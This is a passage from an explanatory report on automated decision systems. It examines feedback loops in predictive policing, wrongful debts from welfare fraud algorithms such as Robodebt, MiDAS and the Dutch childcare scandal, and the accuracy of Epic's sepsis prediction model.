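In month 24 of the example, A had 10% of the patrols and B had 90%. The department keeps 90% of the 10 incidents from A, which is 9, and 10% of the 99 from B, which is 9.9. These numbers are in the same ratio as the true crime rates, 10 to 11, so the next month's patrol split returns to 47.6% for A and 52.4% for B.

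A department could do this without access to the software's code, because the correction only filters the input data. Ensign's team tried it on PredPol in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Without the filter, the forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct split. With the filter, they fluctuated around the correct split but were still quite noisy. Discarding data probably contributes to the noise. In month 24, the department would discard about 90 of its 109 incidents. Survey statisticians waste less data by keeping every observation and weighting it in inverse proportion to its chance of being collected.

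The correction also depends on assumptions that real departments may not meet. Someone must know how likely a patrol was in each place, and every place needs at least some patrols, because weighting can't replace missing records. Most importantly, officers must discover the same share of actual crime wherever they patrol. If they search more people in B than in A for the same behaviour, the filter corrects for the extra patrols but not the extra searches. Ensign's team accepts that its solutions may stop working without accurate discovery and reporting.

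### How much reports from residents help

PredPol responded to the Oakland simulation by saying that it used neither arrests nor drug offences. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, record this reply and a similar one from the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, who said that their crime data came from victims' reports. Victims' reports arrive from both districts whether or not an officer is there, so they provide evidence about the unpatrolled district, which is missing from the plain urn model.

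The urn model can estimate how much difference that makes. Let discovered incidents have a weight w_d and reported ones a weight w_r, adding up to 1. If both kinds occur at the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B, the long-run share x of patrols in the quieter district A solves:

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r λ_A = 0, where Δ = w_d(λ_B − λ_A) and R = w_r(λ_A + λ_B)

The table applies this formula to two pairs of crime rates and gives the share of patrols that the busier district would receive in the long run.

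| Crime rates | Correct share | Reports have half the weight | Reports have a tenth of the weight | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 53.6% | 62.4% | 100% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 73.2% | 91.1% | 100% |

Giving reported crimes even a small weight prevents complete runaway, and giving them a large weight leaves little distortion. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while officers on the scene report about 6%. If officers' discoveries made up 6% of the records and the two districts' crime rates were 10% and 20%, the district with more crime would receive about 67.5% of patrols, less than one percentage point above its share of crime. In Ensign's simulation of PredPol itself, however, the software seemed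 to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

The risk of a feedback loop differs greatly between types of crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field experiment targeting violent crime in Pittsburgh, notes that loops remain possible with victimless crimes such as drug offences, where officers have more discretion. According to Akpinar and colleagues, officers in the experiment made four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so the patrols could hardly have added many newly discovered crimes to the data.

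Breaking the feedback loop doesn't make crime records accurate, because people in some places report crime less often. Akpinar's team simulated crime in Bogotá using a victim survey, then forecast hot spots from reported crimes alone. In the survey, the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, the software predicted only 20.4% as many hot spots as there were. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it predicted 126.1% as many. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places, since reporting also varies within a district.

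Crime reports also partly depend on policing. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that people are more willing to report crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce reports from a neighbourhood, making it look safer than it is and creating a feedback loop that reduces patrols there instead of increasing them.

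### The Los Angeles field trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested PredPol's method against human analysts. Every day, officers received maps with 20 boxes to patrol. A random draw decided whether the software or an analyst chose the boxes, and the officers weren't told which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used the arrest records to check for racial differences. Akpinar's team describes these researchers as affiliated with PredPol.

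The shares of arrests involving Black, Latino and white people were similar on days when police used the software and days when they did not. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise significantly on days when police used the software, but arrests inside the boxes marked for patrol roughly doubled.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in software's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, software |
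|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The software's boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime stayed level or fell. This is evidence against the Oakland simulation's assumption that officers find more crime in a place simply because the software sent them there. The doubling of arrests still matters, because a system that used arrests as input would have recorded twice as many in the places it had picked. The Los Angeles software used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system relied on arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

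The racial comparison inside the boxes is weak evidence of equality because the numbers are small. In Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158 while arrests of white people stayed at 6. Black people's share of the arrests rose from 70% to 76%, but the test across all three divisions could not distinguish such changes from chance. The trial tested only whether the software made arrests more biased than the analysts did, not whether arrests were biased to begin with.

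The experiment was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The software and the analysts alternated at random from day to day in the same divisions, so the analysts soon had access to anything officers recorded on the software's days. A distortion that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison.

### What patrols did to the record

Jabri came closer to observing a step of the loop, in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used. Officers received the new boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones that they did not.

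Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, from an average of roughly 9. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, possibly because residents are more likely to report shots when police are nearby, or because officers heard the shots themselves. There was also weak evidence of an increase in traffic incidents.

PredPol's forecasts used both the serious crimes and the gunshot calls. A box where patrols prevent burglaries will produce fewer records and may drop off the list, while a box where patrols bring in more gunshot calls is more likely to stay on it. So the feedback can run either way, depending on which crimes a department includes. The boxes also widened a racial gap in arrests for serious violent crime, which fell for white people without a proportional fall for Black people. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so these are the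 effects of giving officers a box, whether or not they patrolled it.

### The Plainfield audit

*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2023) compared PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, with crimes reported there between February and December 2018. The company maintained that patrols deter crime, which would make a correct prediction look false. The journalists therefore used patrol records to exclude the 129 predictions for areas that officers had visited, leaving 23,631 predictions.

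Fewer than 100 of the software's predictions matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. These rates reflect the number of predictions as much as their quality. The software produced 80 a day, while people reported only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, so the success rate would have been only 1.4% even if each crime had matched one prediction. A more damaging result is that the software anticipated only 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%.

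Captain David Guarino told reporters that the department dropped the software because it hardly used it, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). A retired sergeant had praised the software on the company's website and described training more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. The records fit Guarino's account better. Officers visited only about one box in 180, and the department said those visits were coincidental, so the feedback loop could not have operated in Plainfield. The audit provides evidence about the software's accuracy but doesn't show what happens in a city where police follow the predictions.

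An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo had found that the software disproportionately picked low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across 38 jurisdictions. The Markup later explained that in the 11 jurisdictions that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. A department may buy a system and supply it with data for years without changing its patrols much.

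### After PredPol

Geolitica planned to shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-planning product called Resource Router. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. But it had bought HunchLab in 2018. The police in Richmond and Milpitas, near Oakland, had already ended their contracts with PredPol.

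Dropping the software doesn't necessarily remove the loop. Many departments used hot spot maps before PredPol, and these also send officers to places with many past incidents. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated both approaches in Baltimore over 300 days, using real crime records and assuming that each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was more accurate on average in seven of eight settings and often fairer, but they concluded that its bias grew faster and might become worse in the long run. That conclusion depends on the measure used, because in five of the eight settings the gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of police grew fastest with an ordinary map of the past month's crimes.

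In some settings, the simulated police unexpectedly became concentrated in white neighbourhoods. In Indianapolis, by contrast, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders found that Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A simulation of one city is therefore a poor guide to another, and Semsar and colleagues recommend that each city run its own simulation before adopting a system.

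The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in July 2026 that place-based forecasting is a natural extension of hot spot policing and could help departments use scarce officers well, though it acknowledged mixed results and concerns about bias. Some newer systems select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* quoted a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass names or leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the results of searches during these stops were used to choose which drivers to stop next, the same feedback loop would arise, because police find contraband only in the cars they search.

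## Welfare fraud detection and debts that were not owed

A welfare agency that suspects an overpayment can ask the claimant to disprove it and may treat a missing reply as confirmation, whereas police who search a car and find nothing usually have to let the driver go.

Agencies identify suspect claims mainly through data matching and risk scoring. In data matching, software compares what a claimant reported with another body's records, such as tax or travel data, and flags differences. In risk scoring, a model uses past cases to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong. A flag from either method is only a reason to ask questions, but in the cases below, agencies stopped payments, calculated debts or imposed penalties, and left claimants to show that the agency was wrong.

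Reversing the burden of proof also distorts the figures by which an agency judges its system. Suppose software flags 1,000 claimants, of whom 400 really received too much. If the other 600 all prove their entitlement, the agency records 400 overpayments, a success rate of 40%. If half of the 600 miss the letter, can't find old payslips or give up, the agency records 700 overpayments and a success rate of 70%. In general:

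recorded success rate = π + (1 − π) × (1 − r)

Some flagged claimants were not overpaid, and only some of them manage to prove it. A longer form or a shorter deadline reduces the share who succeed, so fewer of the system's errors are discovered and it looks more accurate. The agency also records the extra debts as money recovered, so its accounts do not reveal the error.

### Robodebt and income averaging

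Australia's Department of Human Services ran the debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. Software divided a person's yearly employment income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they did not.

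A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman who is out of work for the first half of the tax year correctly reports no income and receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in all.

| Her 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
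|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The tax record and her reports are both correct. The debt comes entirely from dividing her annual income by 26, which gives the right fortnightly income only for someone with steady earnings. An expert report to the later Royal Commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, noted that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

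According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly $2,000 each, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. These totals don't show how many people owed nothing. When the department recalculated some debts properly, they were at least as large as the amount it had already collected.

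### Four years of warnings

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. A growing total of debts therefore made the plan appear to be on schedule. Claimants were badly placed to correct errors in their debts, because the scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year and many would have needed records that were several years old.

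Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, an official at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

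After the scheme began, a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. Each ruling helped only one person, much as each successful appeal over the Colombian police cartoon restored only one post, and the department kept using the method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing such first-instance rulings when they involve significant points of law, and creating a system to alert senior officials to them.

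The scheme's best defence came from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in early 2017 after months of complaints. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that the investigation found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt" and that it did not flag significantly more discrepancies than the earlier manual process. The calculations were accurate if claimants supplied the correct fortnightly figures. But The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reports that the investigation also found the project had shifted "complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

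A caseworker who obtained the payslips in the example above would have seen at once that there was no debt, but one instructed to accept the average would have confirmed the debt. The department needed someone to look for the missing facts, and it had left that job to claimants.

Claimants, lawyers and journalists had publicly criticised the scheme since 2016, but the government ended it only when it faced losing in court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging broke social security law. That November, Deanna Amato was challenging the government in the Federal Court, as the submissions in Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2019) record. The court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt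 Scheme*. The government then cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised refunds.

### What Robodebt cost

The refunds of about $751 million were separate from any compensation (Maurice Blackburn, *Robodebt class action settlement approved*). A class action led to a first settlement of $112 million in 2021. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, said it should have been obvious to those in charge that many recipients had no stable income (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*).

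The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also uncovered thousands of documents that allowed lawyers to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The government agreed to a new settlement. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015.

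On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement. It provides up to $475 million in compensation and $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, on top of the $112 million. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750. Others can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The court expects the last payments by July 2028.

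About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The government had hoped to save $1.7 billion.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Two years before Robodebt, the American state of Michigan had gone further by automating both fraud rulings and penalties. Its unemployment agency's $47 million computer system, MiDAS, handled both, in many cases without any employee taking part. It did this from October 2013 to August 2015, and applied the same process to cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

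The state later reviewed the findings in two rounds. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the first figures, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final ones.

| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
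| Final review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, computer and then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The first review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud. The 85% figure is the better estimate of how often the computer was wrong on its own, because it covers more cases. However, it measures wrongful findings of fraud, not debts that nobody owed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

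An earlier breakdown makes that defence harder to accept in full. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) gave the reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 a week, including in the seven weeks for which they claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. The federal Department of Labor had disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of the reversals may therefore reflect missing proof rather than innocence.

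All 6,872 of those reversals came from cases in which staff played some part. The rates of 85% and 44% suggest that investigators prevented many mistakes, although the cases that reached them may already have been different. But investigators also left many wrong findings in place. Quarterly averaging accounted for most of those reversed by May, and human review does little to catch an error in the rule that the reviewer is applying.

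Claimants appealed in only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. An agency that looked only at uncontested cases would have seen tens of thousands of apparently successful fraud findings.

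Lawyers for claimants, a local television station and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, forced the review. The governor's office had argued that state law barred reopening cases more than a year old. Michigan Public (2016) reported Levin's reply that, according to the Department of Labor, the limit did not apply to cases the state had handled in breach of federal rules. The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in August 2015, though one of the lawyers doubted that people were reviewing every case after that. The agency later refunded $20.8 million.

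### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration used a risk model to help choose which parents to check. Law and official conduct determined what happened to parents whose paperwork contained a mistake, although accounts of the Dutch scandal often put the algorithm at its centre.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, briefly describes the model. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications for childcare allowance and used several dozen indicators. Staff then checked the applications it selected by hand and could ask parents for more documents. The report cites the Dutch data protection authority, which ruled in 2020 that the model was discriminatory because it used applicants' nationality for an indicator of Dutch citizenship. The model used nationality in this way from at least March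 2016 to October 2018. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles, so its severe conclusions concern the law and the people who applied it.

The most damaging practice was called "all or nothing". For example, if a parent received €10,800 in allowance for a year and paid only €1,000 of the €1,200 they had to add themselves, the administration reclaimed the whole €10,800. It could have reclaimed only the missing €200, as its own officials proposed in 2014. If it also judged that the parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal instalments, which would be €450 a month in this example. Reporting late that childcare had ended was a common reason for that judgment. The law did not explicitly require any of this. In 2009 the government's lawyer had advised that the administration could set a lower allowance and assess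 each case on its merits, and had called the strict reading of the law only "arguable".

The administration also acted against whole groups. In 2013 it set up a team to find fraudulent childcare organisations. When the team suspected one, the administration could stop the allowance of every parent who used it before investigating any of them. Officials assumed "80% wrong/20% correct", with no figures to support it. In the best-known case, CAF 11, they treated several hundred families this way even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation. Officials suspected these parents because of the organisation they used, without needing a risk score.

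Even with a perfectly fair model, the administration's other practices would still have ruined parents over small mistakes, though the harm would have been distributed differently. If it had kept the discriminatory model but demanded proportionate repayments, foreign parents would still have faced more checks than Dutch ones, but a missing €200 would have cost them only €200. The two problems may also have reinforced each other. If staff recorded trivial slips as incorrect applications, a model trained on those records would have flagged more people likely to make such slips.

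Adding a human reviewer would have achieved little, because people already carried out the checks. Caseworkers thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith, and objections went to staff who were not independent of the first decision. The benefits department also had a financial incentive to cancel allowances. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by reducing incorrect awards, so each allowance it cancelled counted towards the target.

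The Council of State, the highest administrative court, approved the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, and ministers treated each complaint as an isolated case. The administration could defend itself by citing those rulings and a real fraud in which a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits. Parliament had also enacted the benefits law without a hardship clause, after the cabinet argued that the administration had to work like a machine.

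Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented affected parents, used internal documents to expose the practice, according to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*. The National Ombudsman reported on CAF 11 in August 2017. In March 2017, an official had argued in an internal memo for compensating the parents, but nobody passed the memo to the responsible minister.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. It had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters and promised affected families at least €30,000 each, according to DutchNews (2021). Authorities removed hundreds of children from their parents' homes as a result of the scandal, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The same article says a second parliamentary inquiry found that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help completing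 forms just as penalties for mistakes became harsher.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose it, but many don't tell HMRC. In 2025 HMRC looked for them using Home Office travel data, mainly the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

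The passenger details recorded who intended to fly, so they included people who never boarded. One family did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. HMRC also used only flight data, so anyone who flew out and came back by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border seemed never to have returned.

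The table uses figures as of April 2026 from the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by employment check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended although eligible | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
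| Ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 628 |

The pilot did not reveal the problem, partly because it tested a different procedure. In the pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence that claimants were still working in Britain and removed those who were. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, decided that this check was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. For travel to most European countries, claimants received an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

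The pilot wrongly suspended payments to 1,411 families, well over a third of those it affected. HMRC considered it a success because it found claimants ineligible in 61% of the pilot's enquiries, compared with 50% for its other checks on child benefit. HMRC also stopped the benefit of anyone who did not reply to its letter, so the claimants it counted as ineligible, 2,245 in the pilot and 9,010 in the rollout, may include eligible people.

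Checking employment first in the rollout could have spared 5,327 families, or 38% of those wrongly suspended. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments, and 48% of all suspensions would have been wrong. The check covers only employees whose tax goes through payroll, so it cannot clear parents who are self-employed or not working. Better travel data or a letter before the suspension would have helped those parents more. These figures may slightly exaggerate the errors, because HMRC later let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents and used a more lenient employment check than in the pilot.

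HMRC tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented but had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. Complaints about child benefit did not increase, but phone calls rose from 4% of open cases in one week of mid-September to 13% two weeks later. By the end of October, after the problem had become public, HMRC had confirmed that about 15% of the claimants were eligible, according to BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The final share was four times as high. The early count was low because HMRC could not tell a wrongful suspension from a justified one until staff had processed the family's evidence.

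*The Detail*, a Northern Irish news site, and the *Guardian* broke the story, and members of Parliament took it up. HMRC changed its procedures within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, far faster than the agencies in the other three cases did. It stopped opening new enquiries, restored the employment check and apologised.

HMRC maintains that it used no automated decision-making, since staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. This defence is weak because staff suspended payments before anyone had checked employment records. Its other arguments are stronger. Before the rollout, HMRC judged that targeted enquiries would burden fewer people than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility, and it estimates that the 23,794 enquiries saved £60 million. It has also pointed to the low compensation total of £3,200 for 51 people, but it compensates only claimants who can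 show financial loss or distress.

The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying such methods but control the risks better. HMRC resumed in March 2026, opening 50 new enquiries a week and later 100. It now checks employment first, uses ferry and rail data, and no longer pursues Northern Irish claimants over trips to Ireland. Families still have to prove that they live in Britain, but they keep their payments for at least a month while they do so.

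## Hospital sepsis alarms

A false alarm in a hospital usually does far less harm to the patient than a false fraud flag does to a claimant. A nurse checks the patient and finds nothing new. The larger harms are indirect. Staff who see many false alarms may stop responding to alarms, and the treatment that follows a correct alarm changes the records later used to train the software.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that it leads to about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and cites research linking each hour of delayed treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors can usually tell afterwards that a patient had sepsis, but the early signs are ambiguous.

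### How a patient's record becomes an alert

A deterioration model is software that uses a patient's electronic record to estimate how likely the patient is to become seriously ill. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic record software company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used in American hospitals. Its first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression that gave each input from the record a fixed weight, added up the weighted values and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100.

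At the University of Michigan's hospital, the software recalculated each patient's score about every 20 minutes and alerted staff when a score reached 6. A hospital committee had chosen that threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

### The Michigan validation

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they reviewed about 38,500 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

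The Michigan researchers measured the scores' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

The model triggered alerts for 18% of all patients, or roughly 6,900 people, but only 12% of them had sepsis. Since 7% of all patients had sepsis, an alert gave staff little new information. The model also missed 67% of sepsis cases, about 1,700 patients.

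The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that even if staff responded only to a patient's first alert, they would have to examine eight people to find one case of sepsis. If they re-examined patients every time the Epic model's score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

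Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered Epic's definition of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

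Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that the low threshold suited a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases and left the AUROC unchanged. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because the model's accuracy does vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

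### Predictions made after doctors suspected sepsis

An alert is most useful if it arrives before a doctor suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked how often the Epic model's alerts came that early, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

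| Predictions counted | AUROC | Precision | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, an alert was no better than picking patients at random. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score. When the patient later met the formal criteria, the software appeared to have predicted the sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage.

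Other medical models also learn from staff behaviour. *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Beam and colleagues, 2022) notes that the hour of a blood test can predict a patient's outcome better than the test's result, because a test at two in the morning implies an emergency. A model may also learn that patients visited by a chaplain are more likely to die.

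Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The record also holds less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign that sepsis was suspected and 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran's team built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

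Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model with different workflows had published good results for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Both findings could be correct, because even when a doctor learns nothing new from an alert, it may speed up treatment if it brings a nurse or pharmacist to the bedside.

The formal criteria for sepsis are a poor target for prediction models. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases recommended starting antibiotics, on average, seven hours before the patient met the standard definition, Sepsis-3. A model could therefore predict Sepsis-3 onset six hours ahead and still raise its alarm after a doctor would have started treatment.

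### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of fixed weights, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set separately in each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's precision was 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 on only the predictions made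 before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. In the cases it caught, it typically flagged sepsis 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs appeared.

The update therefore largely fixed the fault that Kamran's team had found, but many of its alerts are still false. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient whose sepsis began within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones accurate. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

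The comparison also left out some of the sickest new arrivals. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong's team excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less often, or more slowly, to alarms after many false ones. If 12% of alerts are correct, a nurse who dismisses them all is right 88% of the time. Each false alarm gives the nurse another reason to dismiss the next one, though the nurse can't know in advance whether that one is real.

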